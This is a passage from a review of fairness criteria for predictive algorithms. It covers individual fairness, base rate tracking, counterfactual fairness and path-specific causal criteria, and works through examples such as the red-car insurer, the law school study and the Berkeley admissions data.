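The move from indecision to equal distances is doubtful. The example is meant to show that being unable to choose between two people is different from finding them equally good, so there is no reason to represent indecision by equal numbers. The metric also doesn't have to rank the applicants. It could place Bridget and Claire 0.05 apart, and Claire's two applications 0.01 apart. Bridget's and Claire's chances could then differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the retake could change Claire's chance by at most 1 point. The committee could accept both limits without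 deciding who is better.

The committee's values may not determine whether a distance of 0.05 is better than 0.15. Since underestimates are safe, the committee could use the smallest distance that its members find plausible. Fleisher suggests using a partial ranking of how similar people are instead, but this would place weaker limits on how differently a rule could treat them.

### Comparing groups instead of individuals

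Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, would give up the similarity metric. Eva imagines an algorithm that predicts who will like the next James Bond film and asks which viewers are similar for that purpose. A second algorithm could define similarity by finding the features that best predict the outcome, but it might be unfair too, and testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Several equally accurate algorithms may also rely on different features, which would give different metrics and no principled way to choose between them.

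Eva proposes base rate tracking as an alternative: the difference between two groups' average risk scores should equal the difference between their base rates (the share of each group that has the predicted outcome). If 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another default on their loans, the average scores should differ by 10 percentage points. The upper limit on this gap is a group version of the Lipschitz condition, but the lower limit has no equivalent there because the Lipschitz condition never requires different treatment.

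Base rates are easier to estimate than similarity, although biased records can distort them. The bigger weakness of base rate tracking is that it constrains only average scores, which does not protect individuals. A lender who gave everyone in the first group a risk score of 20 per cent and everyone in the second 10 per cent would satisfy it while judging people by their group alone. Eva claims only that base rate tracking does as well as the Lipschitz condition when combined with other group criteria, so those other criteria would have to rule this lender out.

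Base rate tracking doesn't support blindness either. The group-blind diabetes model described earlier would fail it, because the model overestimated risk for some groups and underestimated it for others.

### Whether blindness avoids these problems

A bank that deletes race to avoid the difficulty of justifying a similarity metric still has to decide whether to keep postcode, income and the hundred shopping habits. Each of these choices is a judgement about what is relevant to a loan. Writing about similarity metrics, Eva asks of features that correlate with a protected attribute, "how much correlation is too much?" A bank with a group-blind rule has to answer the same question.

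A group-blind model also compares people. It treats applicants who differ only in race as identical, and its training on past records determines how much every other difference counts. The objections to individual fairness mostly apply to it too. A blind college can reject everyone, and a blind risk tool can inflate every defendant's score. Past admissions decisions can contain the same prejudices as arbiters' answers. A blind model that scores applicants also has to weigh Bridget's volunteering against Claire's prizes, and usually nobody has to defend the weights.

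A blind rule requires less agreement, because people can agree to leave race out without agreeing on how much every other difference should count or how many points to add to anyone's score. Whoever sets those numbers has power over applicants and could misuse it. The bank decides how much an applicant's postcode should count under such a rule, so someone who distrusts the regulator more than the bank has a reason to prefer a blind rule.

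## Counterfactual fairness

A bank deciding how much an applicant's postcode should count could ask how race affected where people live, estimate that effect and remove it. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva based a definition of fairness on this idea in 2017. It requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group, taking into account whatever else about them would have been different as a result.

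### The link to the 2012 paper

Kusner and colleagues reject fairness through unawareness because of redundant encoding. They credit work on individual fairness with highlighting "the need for expert knowledge" about how the protected attribute relates to other features. For the same reason, they propose using knowledge of how all the features are related, "even if strong assumptions are necessary".

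*Fairness Through Awareness* had a direct but limited influence on counterfactual fairness. The paper calls for human insight when comparing people from different groups, but does not use a causal model to express it. Kusner and colleagues took their causal framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and describe a 2016 paper by Johnson, Foster and Stine as perhaps the closest earlier work.

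Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, give the 2012 paper a smaller role, although Moritz Hardt worked on both. They compare the similarity metric to matching, a method that can estimate the effect of a medicine by comparing each patient who took it with a similar patient who did not. But they write that individual fairness had "not yet gained traction", and they name as their starting point Hardt, Price and Srebro's finding that two situations that seem to call for different judgements can produce identical statistics.

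*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018), a review by the four researchers who proposed the 2017 definition, compares individual fairness to matching. It suggests that two people whom the metric places close together can serve as counterfactual versions of each other. However, matching compares people only on features that the treatment could not have affected. Here the treatment is race, which may affect most of what a bank knows about an applicant. The 2012 paper therefore seems to have given the causal work a problem and a need for expert knowledge, but not a method.

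### How to calculate a counterfactual

A structural causal model has three parts. The observed variables V appear in the data, such as race and income. The background variables U are unobserved factors that nothing in V causes. The equations F define how each observed variable depends on its direct causes and background factors.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, and let X measure how strongly the driver prefers red cars. With simple numbers, the preference and the accident risk Y are

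X = A + U and Y = U.

The insurer follows three steps to find out what would have happened to a particular driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 if that driver had been in the other group.

1. Abduction: use the observations to infer the background factors. Here U = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the new value, A = 0.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on A. The driver's preference becomes X = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the accident risk stays at 0.5.

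In many models the observations do not determine U exactly. Abduction then gives a probability for each possible value of U, and the last step gives a range of possible results instead of a single result.

### The definition, and why changing one entry is not enough

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every prediction y and every other possible value a′ of the attribute,

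P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides start from what the predictor's designer knows about the person, X = x and A = a. The left side concerns the prediction the person actually gets, and the right side concerns the one they would have got if their attribute had been a′, including any changes this would have caused in their other features.

Some versions of individual fairness use a simpler test, which changes only the entry for race in someone's record. Every group-blind rule passes it. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) explains that this test falls short because gender influences other features, so changing the gender entry in a man's record does not describe the woman he would have been. The test is easy to confuse with counterfactual fairness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes variants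 of counterfactual fairness that count how many predictions would change if people's demographic information changed, "keeping all other factors fixed". If those factors include the other recorded features, every group-blind rule gets a perfect score.

The simple test can also make a fair rule look discriminatory. Suppose the insurer predicts risk with Ŷ = X − A. The driver with X = 1.5 and A = 1 gets a prediction of 0.5. In the other group, the driver would have had X = 0.5 and A = 0, and the prediction would still have been 0.5. The simple test changes only the entry for A and leaves X at 1.5, which raises the prediction to 1.5.

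The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to base predictions only on variables that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. These can include estimates of the background factors.

Loftus and colleagues explain why it is not enough for the protected attribute A to have no effect on average. A rule could approve half the population only if they belong to group 1, and the other half only if they belong to group 0. Half the population would be approved whether everyone belonged to group 1 or everyone belonged to group 0, so the average effect of group membership is zero. Yet each person would get the opposite decision if they belonged to the other group.

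### The red car

Suppose the two groups of drivers are the same size, and U is independent of A with a variance of 1. An insurer that deletes A and predicts risk from X alone will use the coefficient

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8.

Two equally aggressive drivers from different groups differ by 1 in X, so their predicted risks differ by 0.8. The blind model would charge one of the two drivers more, even though the groups have the same average risk.

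A regression on both X and A gives Ŷ = X − A, which equals U. This removes the gap and, in this simplified model, the error. The same liking for red cars indicates less aggression in a group that tends to like them regardless of aggression. The model can adjust for this only if A is an input, which is the 2012 paper's second objection to blindness.

Subtracting A from X is the same kind of correction as adding 10 points to S applicants' test scores. If belonging to S lowers a person's score by 10 points in a causal model, then treating people alike when they have the same background factors leads to the corrected-score metric. A causal model can therefore supply a similarity metric and a reason for it that people can dispute.

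Using A does not always make predictions fair. Kusner and colleagues also describe a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Because housing is segregated, race affects where people live, and police make more arrests where they have more resources. Background circumstances influence both where people live and how likely they are to be arrested. Let X be how heavily police patrol someone's neighbourhood. Suppose X = A + U as before, but the risk of arrest is Y = U + X. In the table, the gap is the difference between the predictions for two people with the same U in different groups, and the error is the average squared error.

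| Prediction based on | Red car: gap | Red car: error | Policing: gap | Policing: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only (blind) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| X and A, by ordinary regression | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the policing example, a regression on X and A predicts arrests perfectly, including the extra arrests that result from heavier policing. A counterfactually fair rule has to exclude those extra arrests, so it predicts arrests less accurately. Accuracy is a poor standard here because the arrest records reflect the unequal policing.

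### Three levels of assumptions

The equations of real models are unknown, so Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the last.

At level 1, the designer uses only observed features that the protected attribute does not affect. This requires knowing which features those are, but not how the others arise. For race and sex there may be few such features or none.

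At level 2, the designer assumes that hidden factors, independent of the protected attribute, help cause the observed features. The model estimates these factors for each person and bases the prediction on them.

At level 3, each feature is the sum of a value predicted from its observed causes and a remainder specific to the individual. The fair predictor uses these remainders. For example, if the model predicts a test score of 30 for people of a certain race and sex, someone in that group who scored 34 has a remainder of 4.

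The hidden factors at level 2 need names, and a name can suggest more than the model supports. In a study of 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, Kusner and colleagues included a hidden variable called "Criminality", which they assumed was independent of race. They offered the model only as an illustration and did not claim a solid theoretical basis for it. The variable covers whatever else about a man influenced how police treated him, which could include an officer's dislike of his clothes.

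### The law school study

The main experiment in the 2017 paper used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year average grades from college grades and law school entrance test scores. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had influenced all three, so they had no inputs to use at level 1. At level 2, they assumed that a hidden factor, "knowledge", affected college grades, test scores and first-year grades.

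| Model | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, test score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, level 3 | Remainders of college grades and test score | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5 to 6 per cent larger than the full model's. To test the full and unaware models for fairness, the researchers fitted the level 2 causal model to the data and used it to generate students with their actual race and sex, and then with a different race or sex. Both models' predictions shifted when race changed. They hardly shifted when sex changed, because sex had very little influence on grades and test scores in the fitted causal model. The unaware model came closer to counterfactual fairness than the full model but did not achieve it.

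Deleting race made predictions less fair in the red car example but fairer here, probably because race relates to the outcome differently in the two cases. In the red car example, race has no effect on accidents, so including it in the model can only help correct X. If race affects the outcome too, including it can also reproduce that effect in the predictions. For example, if accident risk were Y = U + 2A, a regression on X and A would have a gap of 2, while the blind model's gap would be 1.2.

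The test takes the fitted causal model as true. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers commonly assess causal methods this way, by simulating data from a model that meets the method's assumptions. This is a fair way to check whether a method works when its assumptions hold, but it does not show that race affected real students' grades as the model assumes.

### Whether counterfactual fairness is just statistical parity

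Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds little to statistical parity. By their reasoning, a counterfactually fair rule relies on background factors that are usually modeled as independent of the protected attribute, so its predictions must have the same distribution in every group. They also argue that a "trivial" modification can make any rule with statistical parity counterfactually fair. The designer declares the rule's output to be the hidden background factor and then uses that factor as the prediction. Changing someone's group leaves the prediction unchanged because the declared factor does not depend on the group.

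They also reran the law school study with two simple methods that find each student's percentile within their own group and assign the score at that percentile in the whole population. The errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the level 2 method, and all three methods achieved statistical parity as far as a test could tell. Their version of level 3 had a smaller error, 0.908, but clearly failed to achieve parity. By their own argument, its remainders were then not independent of race and sex, so the causal model behind it was wrong, and checking for parity can expose some errors of this kind.

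Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that calling a number a hidden cause does not make it one. The counterexample imagines that everyone has two scores, X₀, which they would get in group 0, and X₁, which they would get in group 1. Only one of the two is ever observable. Suppose both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. (Silva's worked instance gives both means as 1, but its formulas need means of 0.) The rule standardises each score within its group:

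Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. With these numbers the rule is simply Ŷ = X. It satisfies statistical parity and happens to be group-blind as well.

If someone in group 0 has a score of 2, their score in group 1 would have come from a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 0.5, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.75, so they would probably have received a lower prediction. The rule is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. Nobody can measure ρ, even by assigning people to groups at random, because each person's score can be observed in only one group.

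*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a university could achieve parity by admitting only those women who had faced few barriers. Counterfactual fairness instead requires that each woman have the same chance of admission as she would if she had been a man. With Rosenblatt and Witter's modification, the university could call its policy counterfactually fair by declaring the admission decision itself to be the hidden factor, while still rejecting the women who had faced more barriers.

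The claim that counterfactual fairness implies parity holds more often, but it also has exceptions. Suppose religion is the protected attribute and people's region of birth influences their religion. A rule based on region of birth is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's religion would not change where they were born. But the rule may approve religious groups at very different rates. Kusner and colleagues say that anyone troubled by such a case should usually treat the cause as protected too, as with a mother's race when race is protected. Silva stresses that this is a choice and not part of the definition.

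Silva is right about the definition, but Rosenblatt and Witter have a point about common practice. In the models that researchers usually fit, a counterfactually fair rule satisfies parity, so anyone who rejects parity because groups may really differ has the same reason to reject those models' results. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves only that counterfactual fairness implies parity in a well-known university admissions case, assuming that nothing influences both sex and the other variables. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites Rosenblatt and Witter as having shown the stronger claim that the two definitions are equivalent.

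*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a more exact connection. Its model separates a hidden factor V from chance events, such as a distracting neighbour who keeps someone from finishing their homework. The counterfactual keeps the person's V but draws new chance events. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is the same as statistical parity among people with the same V. Designers can therefore adapt existing methods for parity, but they still need a causal model to work out V.

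### The disabled applicant

Causal models can also go wrong because of who is in the data. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) examine ignorability, an assumption most causal models of fairness make. In the law school example, it means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who did apply. This assumption is natural in a medical trial that assigns treatments at random, but doubtful for law school, because some of those men might never have taken the entrance test if they had been women.

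Fawkes and colleagues imagine an applicant with a disability that halves the time people can study. Anyone who gets good enough grades to apply with this disability is probably exceptional, and would have done extremely well without it. A model that assumes ignorability compares disabled applicants with the other people who applied, so it treats this applicant as someone who would have been an average applicant without the disability.

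Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does recognise such applicants. Suppose two applicants, one of them disabled, both score 70, and the disability lowers the score of anyone who has it by 10 points. The disabled applicant would have scored 80 without it, and the other would have scored 60 with it. A predictor that averages each person's scores with and without the disability rates the disabled applicant at 75 and the other at 65.

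This shows that the definition can reward someone for overcoming a disadvantage, but to apply it the designer must know how large the disadvantage is. Suppose the disability lowers scores by 20 points, and only the strongest disabled candidates apply. Their average might be 70, compared with 75 for other applicants. A model fitted to the applicants would estimate the reduction at 5 points and treat a disabled applicant who scored 70 as equal to someone who scored 75, when the right comparison is with someone who scored 90. Silva agrees that such selection is a serious problem, but considers it a problem for causal modelling in general. The two positions are compatible, since Silva defends the definition while Fawkes and colleagues criticise the models people use to apply it.

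Fawkes and colleagues show that ignorability fails in some datasets. A standard set of American census records on income includes only people who meet certain conditions, such as working some hours. Women in the general population were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be included, but a woman who took part in the census and met the conditions was certain to be included. If ignorability held, her chance of inclusion had she been born male would have been about 1/0.48, or 2.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals for these data.

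### When the disadvantage continues

Silva considers another criticism more fundamental. When a business owner from an ethnic minority applies for a loan, customers may be avoiding the business out of prejudice. A counterfactually fair prediction leaves out the effect of this prejudice on the owner's record, but the prejudice will still be there after the bank makes the loan, so the owner faces a real risk of default and may end up in debt.

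Silva answers that a higher risk of failure does not mean that someone is bound to fail, and that institutions could share the burden when they do. Governments or charities could cover part of the losses on such loans, and a university could help struggling students move to a more suitable course. A bank could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the fair prediction. Kusner and colleagues add that fair lending might increase the number of successful businesses owned by women, and so weaken the prejudice over time. These answers depend largely on help from outside the bank, which an applicant may not get.

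In medicine, ignoring a real risk can harm the patient directly. If a causal model counts race as a cause of diabetes risk, a counterfactually fair prediction has to leave that effect out. The Asian patient with a 2 per cent risk could then miss a useful test, just as with the blind model. Counterfactual fairness makes more sense when the outcome reflects an injustice and someone other than the person being assessed can bear the burden of correcting for it.

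### When people disagree about the causal model

Researchers have applied the definition widely. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) lists uses in clinical risk prediction, ranking, and the classification of images and text, and extends it to education. In each case, the result depends on assumptions that data cannot fully test. One response is to look for a predictor that is approximately fair under several competing models. Rosenblatt and Witter give a standard way to define this, which requires that

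Pr(|Ŷ_{A←a} − Ŷ_{A←a′}| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, there must be at least a 90 per cent probability that changing a person's group would move the prediction for them by no more than 0.05.

Another response is to report a range instead of a single answer. Silva recommends this, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) takes this approach, using scores for the risk of reoffending as an example. In Silva's counterexample, the person with a score of 2 would have averaged 2ρ in the other group, which could be anything from −2 to 2. If experts agree that ρ is at least 0.5, the range narrows to between 1 and 2. An auditor could then say that the person's prediction would drop by at most 1 point on average, without knowing the exact value of ρ.

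The causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, may also be uncertain. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this problem and describes two measures. The positive switch rate is the share of refusals that would become approvals if the person's group were different, and the negative switch rate is the share of approvals that would become refusals. If 200 people were refused loans and 30 of them would have got one if they had been in the other group, the positive switch rate is 15 per cent. Unlike the test that changes a single entry, these measures can reveal a problem in a blind rule.

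Álvarez (2026) points out in *Implementing Causal Perception* that people who agree on the definition may still disagree about whether a rule meets it if they have different causal models. In the test-score example, one analyst might believe that belonging to S lowers scores because it leads to worse schooling. Another might believe that S applicants happen to come from regions with worse schools, and that group membership itself makes no difference. The same scores could fit both accounts. The first analyst would consider a rule that admits people on their raw scores counterfactually unfair, while the second would consider it fair.

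## Causal criteria based on proxies and pathways

When two causal accounts fit the same scores, as in that example, whether a rule counts as fair depends on which account is true. Hardt and colleagues had already used two invented lending scenarios to show that this difficulty affects every purely statistical test of fairness. Later researchers responded with criteria that cover particular proxies for race, or particular routes by which race influences a decision, rather than everything race affects.

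### Two scenarios with identical data

In both scenarios, applicants come from two racial groups of equal size, coded A = 1 and A = −1. About 88 per cent of the first group would repay a loan, compared with 12 per cent of the second.

In the profiling scenario, the lender knows each applicant's financial record and the language they speak at home. The record is related to race only through repayment. The language reveals the applicant's race and has no other connection with repayment. The most accurate score is the financial record plus one point for members of the first group and minus one point for members of the second.

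In the wealth scenario, race affects how wealthy people are, and the chance of repaying depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is the applicant's wealth.

| Applicant | Profiling: record plus race | Wealth scenario: wealth | Score | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.5 + 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Second group | 0.5 − 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 27% |

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that race, score and repayment have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Any test that uses only these three variables must therefore give the same result for both scores, even though only one of them adds points for race. Data on the other features would not distinguish the scenarios unless someone knew what the features meant, because either scenario could produce the same data.

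The paper's own test, equalized odds, shows the problem. It requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. The most accurate score fails this test in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario, the best correction is to use the financial record alone, so the lender ignores race. In the wealth scenario, the best correction is to subtract A from wealth, so the lender uses race and gives equally wealthy applicants different scores.

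### Resolving variables and Berkeley admissions

Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a causal criterion that separates the two scenarios. They call a feature a resolving variable if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of causes runs to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable. If wealth is resolving, the score in the wealth scenario passes. The score in the profiling scenario fails because race affects it directly.

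The standard example for these criteria is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the university admitted about 44 per cent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 per cent of 4,321 female applicants. Within departments, the rates did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

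For example, suppose one department admits 60 per cent of both its male and female applicants, and another admits 20 per cent of both. If three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university will admit 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women.

If department choice is a resolving variable, the only remaining concern is a direct effect of sex on admission. But someone has to decide whether it is resolving, and a critic who thought that schools had steered women away from certain subjects might say it is not. If no variable is resolving, the criterion forbids every causal route from sex to admission, which makes it a causal counterpart of statistical parity.

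Kilbertus and colleagues used the lending scenarios to prove that, even after someone has specified which features are resolving, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can always determine whether the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. The scenarios produce identical data only because of an exact numerical coincidence, and if we assume there are no such coincidences, data can sometimes reveal the causal structure. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that these coincidences arise naturally when someone designs a score so that one influence cancels another.

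Being group-blind can make this criterion expensive to meet. Suppose a test score X depends on sex A and on a resolving variable E, such as the subject someone studied:

X = aA + bE + noise.

If a linear rule receives A, it can subtract aA from the test score and use the rest. Otherwise, it has to ignore the score.

### Intervening on a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a more permissive criterion, which allows the protected attribute to influence a decision unless the influence passes through a proxy. They define a proxy as a feature that the attribute affects and that we think should not influence the decision, such as a name. This criterion depends on what would happen if someone changed the proxy, whereas the non-causal definitions of proxy discrimination described earlier depend largely on what a feature can predict.

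Let P be the proxy and R the prediction. The notation do(P = p) means setting P to p by intervention, whatever its usual causes would have made it. There is no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)).

Suppose an employer has a rating X of each applicant from previous managers, with

X = aA + bP + noise.

Here P is 1 for applicants whose name is common in a minority and 0 for everyone else. A linear prediction has the form R = uP + vX. If someone sets P to p, the prediction becomes

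R = (u + vb)p + v(aA + noise).

The name has no influence only if u = −vb, so the prediction must be

R = v(X − bP).

If managers mark people down by 5 points for such a name, then b = −5, and an applicant with the name and a rating of 70 should be treated as having a 75. The employer can add the 5 points only if the rule takes the name as an input, and deleting the name would leave the penalty in the rating.

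The employer also has to find b, and comparing people with and without the name can give the wrong answer. Suppose 80 per cent of the minority and 20 per cent of an equally large majority have the name, and belonging to the minority lowers ratings by 10 points for reasons other than the name. People with the name will then be rated 11 points lower on average than people without it, but the name accounts for only 5 of those points. Comparing people within the same group would give the right figure in this example, but that requires data on group membership.

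Leaving out a proxy is enough to avoid proxy discrimination if no causal path leads from the proxy to any feature the rule still uses. For example, if examiners mark papers anonymously, a name cannot affect the marks, so an employer who uses only the marks can prevent discrimination through the name by deleting it. Race may still have affected the marks through the applicants' schooling. The decision-maker also has to know which features are proxies. A bank that has not noticed that its model uses a hundred shopping habits would not know to remove them.

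### Which pathways are allowed

A designer can also judge each causal route separately. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along routes that are not allowed. They cite an American court's test for employment discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same".

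To express this test, they imagine that the employer treats a woman as a man, while she keeps the qualifications she has as a woman. Suppose an employer hires 30 per cent of women. It would hire 36 per cent if it treated them as men but their qualifications stayed the same, and 50 per cent if they also had the qualifications they would have had as men. The direct effect of sex is then 6 percentage points, and the effect through qualifications is 14. All 20 points are unfair under counterfactual fairness, but only the 6 are unfair under the court's test.

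An indirect route can also be unfair. Nabi and Shpitser use the example of a physical fitness test, which may be appropriate when hiring for construction work but not for accounting. The route from sex through the test result to the hiring decision is therefore acceptable in construction but discriminatory in accounting. They call the choice of routes a "domain specific issue" and judge definitions of fairness by human intuition. This leaves open whose intuition should prevail when an employer and a rejected applicant disagree.

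*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder case in college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores both through applicants' preparation and through other factors, such as access to coaching. A college might accept the effect through preparation but not the effect through coaching. Suppose that in the earlier test-score example, S applicants lose 4 of the 10 points from a lack of coaching and 6 from weaker preparation. The college would then add 4 points to their scores, while counterfactual fairness would require adding all 10.

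In one proposed way to remove an unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", a distribution as close as possible to the real data in which the effect stays within chosen limits, and base predictions on it. The method averages over features that the protected attribute has affected unfairly, so it loses the information about the individual in those features.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct the features instead. If being a woman reduces continuous employment by two years, their method adds two years to each woman's record and keeps the remaining differences between women. They criticise Kilbertus and colleagues' method for removing the whole influence of such a feature, including the part unrelated to sex.

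Both approaches require an estimate of the effect along each route, which the data may not determine. Nabi and Shpitser write that in fields such as predicting reoffending, it is better to admit failure and wait for a better method than to apply an improper correction. However, their experiments and Chiappa's used the census income data in which Fawkes and colleagues found that ignorability fails, so those data may not determine such effects.

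### Testing the Berkeley data again

Even the Berkeley example is less clear than it seems. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis because a hidden factor might affect both which department applicants choose and whether they get in. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* suggests technical skill as one such factor. For example, if a department discouraged women and only exceptionally strong women applied, equal admission rates there could conceal discrimination.

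The paper develops a test that allows for hidden factors of this kind. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department d and each sex s,

maxₛ Pr(d, admitted | s) + maxₛ Pr(d, rejected | s) ≤ 1.

Suppose 60 per cent of men apply to a department and all of them are admitted, while 60 per cent of women apply and all of them are rejected. If the department ignored sex, at least 60 per cent of people would have to be the kind it admits and at least 60 per cent the kind it rejects. This is impossible because the two shares add up to 120 per cent. A total above 100 per cent is therefore evidence of discrimination, provided that no hidden factor is linked to sex itself.

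The researchers applied the test to Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the condition. They concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, because a causal model with no direct effect of sex fits them, but a model with a direct effect may fit them too.

Passing the test is also very weak evidence of fairness when applicants are spread across many departments. If no department attracts more than half of the men or more than half of the women, neither term can exceed 0.5, so the condition holds even if every department admits all men and rejects all women.

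An average direct effect of zero would not settle the matter either, since one department's bias towards men could offset another's towards women.

### Whether race or sex can be a separate cause

All these criteria treat the protected attribute as something that could change while other things stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this misunderstands what social groups are. Causal diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that someone could alter one causal link without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley diagram, this means that the effect of sex on admission could change without changing its effect on department choice.

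Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. On this view, the expectation that women will choose certain subjects helps to make sex the social category it is. If we remove all such expectations, only physical traits remain, and treating people differently because of those traits would be irrational or mean but would lack the distinctive wrongness of sex discrimination. They propose replacing diagrams of what a group causes with diagrams of what constitutes it, so that people can debate which treatment is wrong in light of what membership means.

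Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that such counterfactuals can be too vague to evaluate. To decide whether Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina, we have to choose which imagined versions of her life are similar enough to the real one, and different choices can give contradictory answers. Kusner and colleagues' definition allows a change in the attribute to change other features, so Kasirzadeh and Smart are inaccurate when they describe it as holding everything else about the person fixed. Correcting this does not settle which imagined person to consider.

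Silva dismisses the general objection as a "zombie" argument. Even if race has many aspects and no single intervention can control them all, some of those aspects could still be causes. This answers the claim that race is too complicated to be a cause, but it does not fully answer the argument from modularity, which is about whether the aspects can be separated.

Another reply is to intervene on something easier to change than the attribute itself. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish the attribute from its proxies partly because nobody can assign people a race at random, but an experimenter can easily change the name on a résumé. Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise suggest studying how decision-makers respond to the race they perceive.

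Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that talk of proxies and most interpretations of résumé experiments repeat the same mistake. They are partly right about interpretation, because a name matters to an employer only through what people associate with the group. But if changing the name on résumés leads an employer to interview fewer applicants, that is still good evidence of unequal treatment, whatever theory of race is correct. The objection is stronger against claims about what someone's grades would have been if they had lived their whole life as a member of another race. It is also a serious problem for criteria that divide the effect of sex into fair and unfair pathways, because these rely directly on modularity.

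### Assumptions that data cannot check

Kusner and colleagues accept that structural equations are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. In a passage Silva quotes, they call the untestable parts of a model conjectures, which researchers should revise if new evidence contradicts them.

Some causal criteria depend on these assumptions more than others. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination compares the distribution of predictions under different interventions, so an experiment that assigned names at random could in principle test for it. Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to the same person in another group, which no experiment can reveal. The proxy criterion is therefore easier to check, but it is more permissive because it leaves out any disadvantage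 that does not pass through the chosen proxy.

A designer can also measure how much a mistake would matter. Kilbertus later developed tools that estimate how unfair a supposedly fair model becomes if hidden factors of limited strength influence the variables. He tested them on the law school data and a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. This analysis can show that a conclusion is fragile, but someone still has to judge how strong the hidden factors could plausibly be.

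### The cost of causally fair admissions

Even a correct causal model may lead to a policy that few people want. Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. Its decision-makers all want more graduates and differ only in how much, if at all, they value admitting members of an under-represented group. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each causal criterion tested led to a policy that all the decision-makers would reject, because another policy produced both more graduates and more diversity.

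They prove that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants under most of the criteria, including counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. The result also covers rules based on the effects of decisions, such as one requiring equal admission rates for applicants from different groups who would graduate if admitted. A similar theorem applies to ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

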